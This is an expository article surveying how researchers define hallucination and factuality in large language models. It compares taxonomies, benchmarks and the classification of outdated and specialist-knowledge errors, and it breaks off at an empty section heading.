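# Factuality and hallucination in large language models: what the terms mean and why outdated and specialist knowledge blur them

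## How language models state facts, and where the word hallucination came from

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text in reply to a written request. Their answers are sometimes false, inconsistent with a document the user supplied, or irrelevant. Most people call all of these failures hallucination, but researchers disagree about which ones the word covers. Some prefer to speak of factuality, meaning how well a model's statements agree with established facts about the world. Researchers disagree most about answers that used to be true and answers in fields such as law or medicine where the model has learned too little.

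### From training text to an answer

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, not by having someone enter them one at a time. After training on thousands of sentences about France, it gives "Paris" a high probability following "The capital of France is", and in that sense it has learned the fact. A fact that appears only once or twice in the text affects the weights much less.

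A language model's training data contain little or no text from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. In practice, the amount of text tapers off around that date instead of stopping abruptly. If a company replaces its chief executive a month after the cutoff, the model's weights still make the old name the more likely answer.

In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies, and adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) lists among the techniques for reducing misleading output. Post-training mostly changes how a model answers, including its tone, how closely it follows instructions, and whether it says "I don't know" when it has little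 relevant information (called abstention). It adds far fewer new facts than pretraining. Afterwards, the weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Newer chatbots can keep notes about a user between conversations, but these are stored outside the weights.

Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can state from its weights alone. A database that stores a pair of names can look up either one from the other, but a model may give the answer in only one direction. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a case in which a model correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but, when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, replied that there was no widely known information.

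The other way to answer is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document collection and places what it finds next to the user's question. The model then continues that longer text by the same next-token procedure. Retrieval can supply facts too recent or too obscure for the weights, but it can also introduce new errors. In another case from Wang and colleagues, the question was about Gerard I, but the search returned a page about Gerard III, Count of Guelders, and his wife Margaretha of Brabant. Although the page was accurate, the model wrongly named Margaretha as Gerard I's wife, and a reader who only glanced at the page might well have missed the error.

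In both settings the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The procedure is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Because the training text is mostly grammatical and assured, the model's sentences are too, so good wording is poor evidence of truth. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes correctly named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named it as KRAS G12D. The phrasing did not indicate which answer was wrong.

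### Translation, summarization, question answering

The word hallucination had a positive meaning when it entered computing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where Baker and Kanade used it for programs that deliberately invent plausible detail to sharpen a blurry image.

The negative sense of "hallucination" took hold in machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) applied the word to translations "completely untethered from the source material". They tried to provoke such translations by changing the source sentence slightly, for instance by inserting a stray token, and checking whether the translation changed beyond recognition. Later writers usually cite the paper under Katherine Lee's name.

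*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a version of this test on a German–English system, with common words inserted at the start of sentences. The experimenters first measured how far the system had memorized each training sentence by comparing its translations of the sentence when trained with and without it. Of the hundred most memorized sentences, 51 produced a hallucination when altered this way, compared with one in a random hundred. The more memorized sentences still produced more hallucinations under a cruder measure of memorization, but the gap shrank to 8 against 4, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how memorization is measured.

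Hallucinations also appeared without any tampering during translation. The same experimenters added some 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total, and the resulting system hallucinated on seven of 21 test sentences. A system trained on clean data produced no hallucinations on those sentences. One German sentence, about a problem that only more rigorous checks would detect, came out as "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Even if that claim were true, it would be a hopeless translation because it has nothing to do with the German sentence.

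Summarization researchers defined hallucination differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues say a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. They collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from each of four systems, along with the sentence a journalist had written to introduce each article. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words. More than 70% of each system's summaries contained unsupported words, as did 76.9% of the journalists' sentences.

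The journalists had drawn on background knowledge that the rest of the article left out, such as the year of a London mayoral election. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. The best system had hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, and all three annotators accepted the content as factual in only about one in nine of those, though requiring a unanimous verdict may have excluded a few more that were true. The systems' unsupported content was usually wrong, but the definition does not require it to be, and Maynez and colleagues argue for tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary.

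All the example summaries in the paper were fluent and on topic. ROUGE, the standard automatic score, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. It was nearly useless for detecting unsupported content, since its rank correlation with the annotators' judgments of support stayed below 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Ji and colleagues drew on this work to define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", the definition that later papers quote most. Its opposite is faithfulness, which is how well an output agrees with the text or instructions the model was given, whether or not these are true. They also kept an earlier division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Suppose a model summarizes a notice that reads "Ashby library will close on Mondays from March." If the summary gives the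 closing day as Tuesday, it contradicts the notice, which makes the error an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that the library opened in 1911, that is an extrinsic hallucination, because readers can neither confirm nor refute it from the notice, even though it may be true. The benchmark HalluLens later gave "extrinsic" another meaning, tied to the training data. Maynez and colleagues had used "intrinsic" a little more loosely, for any misuse of the document's own material. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when given an article that mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty but did not connect them in that way.

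In open question answering, the model answers from its weights and has no document to be faithful to. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for this task, and observed that existing work mostly treated world knowledge as the source. Being faithful to that source means being factually correct. This third sense of hallucination became the main one as models improved and people asked them more questions without attaching a text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate it with a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won.

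The older senses of "hallucination" are still in use, and the same reply can be a hallucination in one sense but not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has been given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might well call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open-domain question answering might not, because it is true.

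### Three complaints under one name

The use of "hallucination" for output unrelated to its source comes from machine translation. Summarization researchers widened it to anything the source fails to support, and question answering researchers also applied it to incorrect output. The word came to cover output irrelevant to the request once researchers began to treat the user's instructions as part of what a model must be faithful to. Wang and colleagues count it as hallucination when a prompt asks for a fairy tale about a rabbit and a wolf and the model writes about a rabbit and a dog, even though a fairy tale makes no factual claim.

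Each of these complaints can apply to a short answer when the others don't. Suppose a user pastes in a leaflet that says "The Eiffel Tower, in Paris, opened in 1899", a misprint for 1889, and asks when the tower opened.

| Answer | Departs from the leaflet | Misses the question | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1899." | no | no | yes |
| "In 1889." | yes | no | no |
| "It is in Paris." | no | yes | no |

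By Ji and colleagues' definition, "In 1889" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the leaflet, even though it is the only helpful reply. A summarization researcher would accept "In 1899" because it matches the leaflet, but a grader of open questions would mark it wrong. "It is in Paris" is true and the leaflet supports it, but it doesn't answer the question, so only someone who counts the question as part of the source would object to it.

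Usage is about as mixed as the table suggests. In *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases for definitions of "AI hallucination" and found no consistent use. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a separate audit of 103 publications on language processing, which included a survey of 171 practitioners. It found that the definition was drifting and that there was a gap between what researchers mean by the word and what people affected by the errors experience.

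### Confabulation, bullshit, and the word that stayed

Other critics object to the metaphor itself. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no outside stimulus, but a language model has no senses. Ji and colleagues defend the term because a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, much as hallucinated text reads as though it were based on something. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory without intending to deceive, as some patients with dementia do. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, likewise argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception.

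Confabulation implies that the model fills a gap in what it has stored with something plausible. That describes an invented date of birth for an obscure person, but it suits other errors less well. De Boer and colleagues point out that a model that repeats a mistake from its training text is misinformed. They also consider "hallucination" the closer analogy for speech recognition programs such as Whisper, which sometimes insert words that nobody spoke, because those programs do receive a signal. By the same reasoning, "hallucination" fit machine translation reasonably well, since the source sentence serves as the stimulus, and became a bad fit only when people applied it to questions that come with no source.

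*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, to mean claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the varying answers about sotorasib. This definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time because its training text contained a common misconception.

In 2024 three University of Glasgow researchers applied a harsher term, "bullshit", to ChatGPT. They used it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. On their account, developers build these systems to be convincing, and the same process produces true and false sentences, so a false output is not a malfunction. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident only that ChatGPT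 produces the soft kind. They also reject "confabulation" because it suggests that something exceptional happens when the answer is wrong.

On this view, correct answers are bullshit too. The label is therefore a criticism of the machine as a whole and can't be used to identify or count its errors. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an opinion piece by a scholar who has published a reply, rejects the charge as a misunderstanding of both the philosophy and the technology. The charge has at least one technical weakness, because "built to be convincing" describes pretraining better than the whole process. Developers can and do reward accuracy in post-training. Whether this gives a model anything like concern for truth is a separate question, and the Glasgow researchers would presumably say it does not.

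Neither alternative has replaced "hallucination". Smith and colleagues concede in their comparison that it is the more evocative word and the one people already understand. The public took it up quickly, and *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes that Cambridge Dictionary made it word of the year. By then researchers were also using it in their surveys and definitions, where it would have to be replaced term by term. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word in its title even though it calls the broad category unhelpful.

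## Factuality as the wider problem that includes hallucination

Because "hallucination" now covers several complaints, some researchers treat it as one part of the wider problem of factuality. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023), the source of the Tom Cruise and Gerard I examples, makes the fullest case for this. Its lead author, Cunxiang Wang, is a different person from Yuxia Wang, who led another survey of the subject a few months later.

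### One failure with three emphases

In their survey, Cunxiang Wang and colleagues place hallucination, outdated information and domain-specificity (the need for specialist knowledge) under the single heading of factuality because all three lead to answers that contradict the facts. A model may make something up, repeat a fact that has since changed, or get a specialist question wrong because its training text contained too little about the field. The survey's examples include a model that lacked information about Russia's attack on Kyiv and one that misnamed the chief executive of the insurer Generali.

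Research on hallucination focuses on content that has no basis, while research on outdated information concerns facts that newer ones have replaced. Domain-specificity concerns the knowledge a model needs in a field such as medicine.

The broad heading is useful partly because a checker can mark an answer wrong without knowing why the model gave it. FActScore, a method the survey describes, splits a long answer into atomic claims (short statements that each carry one piece of information) and reports the percentage that a reliable source supports. Biographies from several commercial systems of the time, including ChatGPT, scored between 42% and 71%. Accuracy tended to fall as the subjects became more obscure, so FActScore could measure the effect of thin knowledge without a separate category for it.

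The remedies for hallucination and for gaps in specialist knowledge also overlap. In one experiment in the survey, GPT-4 explained legal terms better when software first gave it relevant case law. Some would call that a reduction in hallucination and others an improvement in specialist knowledge, but both count as gains in factuality in the broad sense.

A single answer can also fail in several ways at once. Suppose a lawyer asks about an obscure tax rule that changed last year. The model's training data may have included only the old version, and only once or twice, and the model may have filled in the rest with a plausible figure. It would be hard to tell whether the answer is outdated, underinformed or invented, but anyone who checks the current rule can see that the figure is wrong.

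### A capability and a probability

The survey defines factuality as a model's ability to generate factual content, which includes common sense, general world knowledge and the facts of specialist fields. It defines the "factuality issue" as "the probability of LLMs to produce content inconsistent with established ...".

The factuality issue is the probability that a model contradicts the facts, and factuality is its capability to state them. A model can lack both: if it answers "I don't know" to every question, it never contradicts the facts, but it shows no capability to state them either. A model can also have some of the capability and still be wrong often, like the one that named the target of sotorasib correctly only some of the time.

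The probability of a factuality issue also depends on whether researchers count individual claims or whole texts. If each claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a biography of 50 claims contains at least one falsehood is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The choice of questions matters just as much, since a model that is reliable on capital cities may be very unreliable on medieval nobles.

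In their survey, Cunxiang Wang and colleagues limit the subject to statements with a clear meaning, facts that are not in dispute, and reliable sources such as dictionaries, Wikipedia and textbooks. This sensibly excludes matters of taste and unresolved controversies. But a reliable source can be out of date. A ten-year-old medical textbook may have been excellent when published and still recommend a treatment that doctors have since dropped. Specialist fields may also lack a single authoritative source. Liu and colleagues observe that in healthcare, models must rely on implicit domain knowledge instead. The survey's limits therefore cause the most trouble for outdated and specialist answers, two of the three kinds of failure that Wang and colleagues want to include under factuality.

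### Four kinds of answer

To show how hallucination differs from a factuality error, Cunxiang Wang and colleagues use a table to classify examples by whether each is a hallucination and whether it contains a factuality error:

| | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A correct answer | A tale about a rabbit and a dog when the user asked for a rabbit and a wolf; an answer that names Paris as the capital of France and adds that it is known for the Eiffel Tower |
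| Non-factual | "I don't know"; "Neil Armstrong" as the whole answer to who landed on the moon with Apollo 11 | An entirely fabricated answer |

The remark about the Eiffel Tower is true, but the user didn't ask for it. In the lower left cell, "I don't know" gives the user no facts, and "Neil Armstrong" gives only half the answer, because Buzz Aldrin landed too.

The upper right cell counts against the idea that factuality includes hallucination, because no hallucination could be factual if every hallucination were a factuality problem. The table shows factuality problems and hallucinations as overlapping categories, with only false hallucinations belonging to both. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues could reply that they include the rabbit and the dog to show where their subject ends. That seems fair, but it means that factuality covers only part of what they call hallucination.

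*HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, comes closer to placing hallucination within the wider factuality problem because it defines the term more narrowly. Its annotators count an answer as a factual hallucination if it asserts a real-world fact without support, and classify other incorrect output simply as error. The paper concludes that all hallucinations are errors but not all errors are hallucinations. Under this definition, a true remark about the Eiffel Tower would presumably not count as a factual hallucination. A cautious answer does not count either, but one that falls back on a phrase such as "many people believe" does.

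### Silence, half an answer and one detail too many

The table classifies "I don't know" as non-factual because it relies on the capability definition. Under that definition, a model that can't name the capital of France lacks a piece of factual knowledge. The same reply is not a factual error under the probability definition, since it contains nothing inconsistent with established facts. This difference matters when researchers score abstention.

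Even the capability reading doesn't quite fit the table, because the table sorts individual answers and capability is a property of the model. A single "I don't know" is weak evidence of what the model can do, because post-training may have made it so cautious that it declines questions it could have answered correctly.

The answer "Neil Armstrong" is difficult to classify for a different reason. It is true but incomplete. FActScore would treat it as one supported claim and score it 100%, because the method measures the accuracy of what a model states and ignores what it leaves out. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into detailed types, counts the omission of key details as a factuality hallucination when it leads to an incorrect presentation of the facts. Someone who asks who landed on the moon probably expects a full list and could easily conclude that Armstrong landed alone. If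 that counts as an incorrect presentation, the answer would move from the lower left cell to the lower right.

One problem with the table is that each side allows only yes or no. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, criticizes datasets that treat hallucination this way, since some errors do much more damage than others. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive the wrong care. Wrongly saying that the patient's wife was vomiting probably does little harm, but both summaries would go in the same cell of the table.

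The Eiffel Tower example has the oddest consequences, because if a true detail that nobody requested makes an answer a hallucination, many helpful answers are hallucinations. A model would be hallucinating if it was asked when a shop closes and added that the shop stays open late on Thursdays. The rule comes from summarization, where it makes sense because the reader expects only the contents of a particular document. Even there, Maynez and colleagues wanted to tolerate true additions that improve a summary. A question about the capital of France comes with no document, and most people who ask it set no limit on what the answer may mention.

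The extra detail would be a fault in some cases, such as when a user has asked for a single word to paste into a spreadsheet. The model would then have failed to follow an instruction about length, which has little to do with whether the remark about the tower has a basis.

### Separating support from truth

A more formal scheme helps to locate what goes wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) sets out two competing rules for deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination. Both start by splitting the answer into claims and comparing each claim $c$ with a reference $R$, the text against which a judge checks it. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts it. The rules are then:

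- Faithfulness: the answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim for which $R \not\models c$.
- Factual correctness: the answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim for which $R \models \neg c$, or at least one that is verifiable and untrue.

The two rules can disagree because a claim can lack support without being contradicted. They give these results for the survey's examples and for the misprinted leaflet that dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1899.

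| Answer | Reference | Faithfulness rule | Factual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, known for the Eiffel Tower | "Paris is the capital of France" | hallucination | acceptable |
| "Neil Armstrong" | A text that names Armstrong and Aldrin | acceptable | acceptable |
| "I don't know" | Any | acceptable | acceptable |
| "In 1899" | The misprinted leaflet | acceptable | hallucination |

Sorting answers by whether they are true and whether a source supports them puts the Paris answer where Cunxiang Wang and colleagues would expect it. But it puts "Neil Armstrong" and "I don't know" with the correct answers, because neither contains a false or unsupported claim. The non-factual, non-hallucinated cell would hold falsehoods that the model copied correctly, such as "In 1899", which accurately repeats a false source. Cunxiang Wang and colleagues use that cell for silence and incomplete answers, which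 tell the user too little.

The fairy tale doesn't fit these rules, because a request for a story about a rabbit and a wolf is an instruction and contains no claim that the story could contradict. The survey's hallucination column therefore mixes unsupported claims with cases where the model ignored an instruction.

The answer "In 1889" is true but contradicts the leaflet, so even the factual rule marks it as a hallucination. The rule works well only when the reference is right. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (2024) bases its framework on the distinction between faithfulness to a source and factuality about the world. This distinction at least allows a judge to record both that "In 1889" contradicts the leaflet and that it is true.

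Cunxiang Wang and colleagues do not always maintain that separation themselves. Their list of factuality measures includes Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which by the usual meaning of the words measures faithfulness. Human judges decide whether a passage would still hold with "according to [the evidence]" added at the start. "In 1899" would get full marks because, according to the leaflet, the tower opened in 1899.

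### The confident outdated answer

Outdated answers are the hardest to classify. Suppose a model names a chief executive who left a month after its knowledge cutoff. The answer contradicts the facts today, so it is non-factual by the probability definition, but it is less clear which column it belongs in. It doesn't seem to belong in the fabricated cell, because the executive is real and did hold the post, and the answer is relevant to the question. But the only other non-factual cell is for missing or incomplete answers, and this answer is neither. It may also lead someone to write to a person who has left the company, whereas "I don't know" would prompt them to look elsewhere.

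Ordinary mistakes can also be hard to classify as hallucinations. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is repeating a common misconception, so its answer is false but not entirely made up.

Cunxiang Wang and colleagues could reasonably reply that they drew up the table to compare hallucination with factuality, and that outdated information may not need to fit one of the four cells because it has its own place under the general heading. Their examples are also consistent if "factual" means that an answer states nothing false and leaves out nothing the user asked for. The fairy tale is then factual because the user asked for no facts. The Paris answer is factual too, but "Neil Armstrong" and "I don't know" are not, because they leave out something the user asked for.

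This reading makes the examples fit, but it also makes "factual" a matter of completeness as well as truth, which moves the table further from the probability definition. If hallucination means fabrication, this reading groups the outdated chief executive with "I don't know", even though only the outdated answer misleads. The outdated answer counts as a hallucination if the standard is agreement with the world today, but not if the standard is agreement with the training data. It is a factuality problem in every case, so the broad heading still applies. The table is much less useful for deciding whether the answer is also a hallucination.

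### A second survey keeps the distinction

In *Factuality of Large Language Models in the Year 2024*, Yuxia Wang, Minghan Wang and colleagues (2024) aim to clear up the confusion between the terms. They call hallucination and factuality "conceptually distinct", but acknowledge that people sometimes use the words interchangeably. They define factuality as a model's ability to generate content consistent with factual information and world knowledge, which is close to Cunxiang Wang and colleagues' capability definition. A factuality error occurs when a model fails to learn or use factual knowledge accurately. A hallucination is baseless or untruthful content that is not grounded in the given source.

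The word "untruthful" causes much of the same confusion, since a factual error is usually untruthful too. The mention of a given source is also a problem, because Yuxia Wang and colleagues restrict their survey to open-ended answers without a reference document, so most of the cases they study have no source except the user's request. They therefore say that a factually correct model can still hallucinate by going off topic or giving more detail than the user wanted. This is the same as the Eiffel Tower rule and has the same drawback.

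Their definition of a factuality error also doesn't settle whether an outdated answer counts as one. The model that names the former chief executive may have accurately learned and used a fact that has since changed. Its answer still fails their definition of factuality as consistency with factual information. Their discussion of remedies plainly includes such cases, since they describe improving factuality as replacing "fake, outdated and biased" elements in the model's knowledge.

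They express the aim of those remedies as maximizing P(truth|prompt), the probability of a true answer given the user's request. This looks like the mirror image of Cunxiang Wang and colleagues' probability of a false one, but for a simple question there is a third possibility:

$$P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false}) + P(\text{no answer}) = 1$$

A model that abstains more often can therefore become less likely to give a false answer without becoming more likely to give a true one. This change is an improvement under Cunxiang Wang and colleagues' probability definition, but not under the aim that Yuxia Wang and colleagues set.

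The surveys also differ over how much to separate factuality from relevance. Yuxia Wang and colleagues discuss FELM, a benchmark that counts irrelevance among its four groups of factual errors, but they prefer to keep relevance apart from factuality. In one example, a model asked for a country where most people love playing rugby replied that rugby is a national passion in New Zealand. They report that this reply would count as irrelevant even though it is true. The example is strange, because New Zealand seems a good answer to the question.

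Neither survey's position has clearly changed in later versions. Yuxia Wang and colleagues took the probability definition from the October 2023 version of the other survey, and the definition remains in that survey's revised abstract. Wang and colleagues' own survey appeared at a language-processing conference in November 2024 as *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024). This version has an additional author and no year in its title, but its abstract opens the same way.

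The distinction has had little effect on the choice of datasets. Both surveys list HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, among their tests of factuality. Yuxia Wang and colleagues group it with FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change quickly. A model can therefore score lower on "factuality" on one dataset because it made something up and on the other because its training data were old.

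## Hallucination as any false statement presented as fact

Many researchers instead treat factual error as one kind of hallucination. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use the word for fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". By this definition, a model that names the wrong capital for a country is hallucinating even if the user supplied no document. Under Ji and colleagues' older definition, one would first have to identify the source to which the answer was unfaithful.

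### Two ways to divide the category

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucination into two main types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or has no basis in them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, from text the user supplied, or from the answer's own logic. Alansari and Luqman illustrate the subtypes with these examples:

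| Main type | Subtype | Task | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction | Name the capital of Saudi Arabia | Jeddah |
| Factuality | Fabrication | Name the first person to travel to Mars | Sarah Collins, in 2022 |
| Faithfulness | Instruction | Translate a sentence about plastic pollution into Arabic | An English sentence saying that plastic is common in the ocean |
| Faithfulness | Context | State the harms of plastic pollution, given a passage about marine life | It disrupts recycling in cities |
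| Faithfulness | Logic | Work out 5 + 5 × 5 | 50 |

In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey first circulated in 2023, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into three types by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination conflicts with what the user provided. In their example, a model summarizing a user's note about playing basketball with a friend called Hill calls the friend Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination conflicts with something the model wrote earlier, as when an answer about the NBA commissioner starts with Adam Silver and later calls him Stern. A fact-conflicting hallucination conflicts with world knowledge. Their example is a model that named the wrong queen as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal.

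The two schemes largely overlap. Yuxia Wang and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues' category of faithfulness hallucination combines the input- and context-conflicting types and adds faulty logic.

The basketball example also contains an outdated fact, because Stern was the previous commissioner. Zhang and colleagues classify the error as a contradiction of the start of the answer. If the model had written "Stern" throughout, the error would have been a fact-conflicting hallucination.

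Even this broad usage excludes some bad answers. Zhang and colleagues do not classify an answer as a hallucination if it explains only half the steps for changing a tire or says "Sorry, I don't know". They do, however, include everything that nobody can verify, such as a model's idea for a research paper, so some of what they call hallucination may be true. They admit that others disagree and that such content may be harmless, but say they want "a clear and actionable standard".

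### A type of error or a cause of error

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides factuality hallucinations into six types: wrong entities (such as names and dates), wrong relations between entities, incomplete answers, outdated answers, overclaiming and unverifiable claims. It defines an "outdatedness hallucination" as output that was once correct but no longer is. In its example, a model trained on text from before 2021 names Donald Trump as the current president of the United States when Joe Biden held the office. Trump's return to office in January 2025 made the same answer correct again, so under this definition an unchanged answer can stop being a hallucination.

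Li and colleagues' other example doesn't fit the definition. Asked who won the 2022 World Cup, a model described France's 4–2 victory in the 2018 final. That answer was never correct for 2022. The model's training text probably ended before the tournament, so they seem to have classified the answer by its cause.

A type of error describes how an answer is wrong, and anyone with the right reference can check it. A cause is whatever made the answer wrong, whether in the model's training or in how it produced the answer. If a model asked for a company's current chief executive names the previous one, the answer is outdated whatever the cause. The training data may have ended before the change, the old name may have appeared more often in the data than the new one, or a search may have returned an old page. One cause can also lead to several types of error. A model that has never seen the new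 name could give the old one or make one up.

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, classifies both disputed cases as types of hallucination, called "temporal disorientation" and "domain-specific hallucinations". *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) instead lists outdated knowledge and missing domain knowledge as causes of factuality hallucination, as do Huang and colleagues. Under both approaches, the resulting errors count as hallucinations.

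The knowledge-boundary survey gives a formal definition of what a model doesn't know. A piece of knowledge $k$ corresponds to a set $Q_k$ of questions $q$ that ask for it, each with its correct answer $a$. The model lacks the knowledge if

$$P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } (q, a) \in Q_k,$$

where $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct answer and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. In other words, no way of asking makes the right answer likely. The condition can hold equally for a chief executive appointed last month and for an obscure drug interaction, which is why the survey can treat the two disputed cases together.

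The formula doesn't restrict what the model produces instead of the right answer. According to the survey, models that lack newer information often fabricate facts or fall back on old ones. They could abstain instead, and the survey's third cause, overconfidence, helps explain why they so often don't. Missing knowledge is therefore usually only part of why a model makes a false statement.

One of the survey's examples suggests that models give some outdated answers even though they have learned the newer facts. Llama 2, a Meta model with training data up to 2022, tended to answer with information from years such as 2019. Its weights may well have contained the newer facts, and it might have given them if the question had mentioned the year. The survey calls this prompt-sensitive known knowledge.

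### What speaks for the broad usage

The broad usage matches what users see, a confident sentence that turns out to be false. They usually can't tell whether the model invented it, learned it from an old page or had never come across the right information. A patient who follows advice to take ten times the safe dose of a drug comes to the same harm in every case, so a public warning that covered only invented doses would be inadequate.

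The harm from a false statement depends on how the reader takes it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* contrasts a hedged claim that a user notices and discounts with a confident one that the user acts on. The usual taxonomies give both the same label because they classify only the text. This supports keeping "presented as fact" in the definition, but it doesn't support sorting falsehoods by origin.

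The broad usage is also practical to apply, because researchers can check whether a statement is false using only reliable information about the world. To decide whether it departs from a model's training data, they would need access to that data, which developers often keep private. To test models on 8,770 questions in five fields, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 split each answer into factual statements and judge them true, false or unknown. On ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 of the questions, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human annotators between 91.5% and 94.7% of the time, depending on the field.

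On the full set, 14.66% of ChatGPT's answers on biomedicine and 47.19% of its answers to general questions contained at least one false statement. The rates in ordinary use were probably much lower, because Li and colleagues chose questions on which ChatGPT's answers varied. The general questions were also especially hard, so the difference between the two rates doesn't establish that the model knew more about medicine than about other subjects.

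Their procedure is less suited to outdated answers, because GPT-4 judged the statements from its own parametric knowledge. If its training ended before a company changed its chief executive, it would probably accept the old name. A checker needs an up-to-date reference to catch such errors, but it does not need the tested model's training data.

The score also covers less than the taxonomy, because Li and colleagues counted only statements judged false. Their definitions class an invented book title as a hallucination, as well as a list of eight real titles when the user had asked for ten. But the invented title would not have raised the rate if GPT-4 had marked it "unknown", and the short list would not have raised it either.

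### Whether subtypes make up for the breadth

The main objection to the broad usage is that it makes the word useless for diagnosing errors. A developer who learns that a fifth of a model's answers are false still doesn't know whether to add newer data, add specialist text, or train the model to abstain more often. Liu and colleagues would keep "hallucination" for errors that come from a mistaken picture of the world and use another name for errors that can occur even when the picture is right. They argue that this distinction would help explain why a remedy works in some settings and fails in others. The HalluLens benchmark paper also objects to taxonomies that mix hallucination with factuality.

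Defenders of the broad usage can reply that subtypes supply the detail the general word leaves out, just as a doctor can call two illnesses infections and still treat them differently. Alansari and Luqman's review of detection methods offers some support for this. They find that checking an answer against retrieved documents works well for factual errors if the documents are good. Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers can expose faulty logic and conflicts with the context, but it is less reliable for subtle factual errors. Methods based on signs of uncertainty often miss errors the model makes confidently. A developer who knows the subtype can therefore better choose a detector.

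The reply is weaker for the disputed cases. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, naming a former chief executive and answering "Jeddah" are both factual contradictions, although newer training data would help with only one of them. Li and colleagues' scheme separates the two, but their main scores, the share of statements that are false and the share of answers that contain a false statement, combine all the types.

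The subtypes are also hard to apply consistently. Alansari and Luqman describe a fabrication as something that cannot be verified with real-world information, but the claim about Sarah Collins is known to be false because nobody has been to Mars. They also give a passage saying that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and they classify the answer that the painting dates from the 17th century as a context inconsistency. The passage gives no date, so the answer conflicts with it only for a reader who already knows when Leonardo lived. The sum in the table above is a false statement about arithmetic, so it could also be classified as a factual contradiction. Since the subtypes are hard to apply even to textbook examples, annotators will probably disagree more when they label real answers.

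Even if applied perfectly, the subtypes would describe how an answer is wrong but not explain why. Li and colleagues ran separate experiments to study causes. In one, they sorted 5,000 subjects into ten groups by how often Wikipedia mentions them, then asked ChatGPT and a small version of Llama 2 to introduce about a hundred from each group. Both models hallucinated least on the most frequently mentioned group, which suggests that having little training text about a subject is one cause of false statements. However, Wikipedia was only a stand-in for the models' actual training data, and obscure subjects may also be harder for GPT-4 to judge.

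The reply is partly right. Subtypes help with detection, and a scheme with a type for outdated answers at least makes it possible to count them. Huang and colleagues connect remedies to causes, but to do so they need a list of causes separate from the subtypes.

### How common the broad usage is

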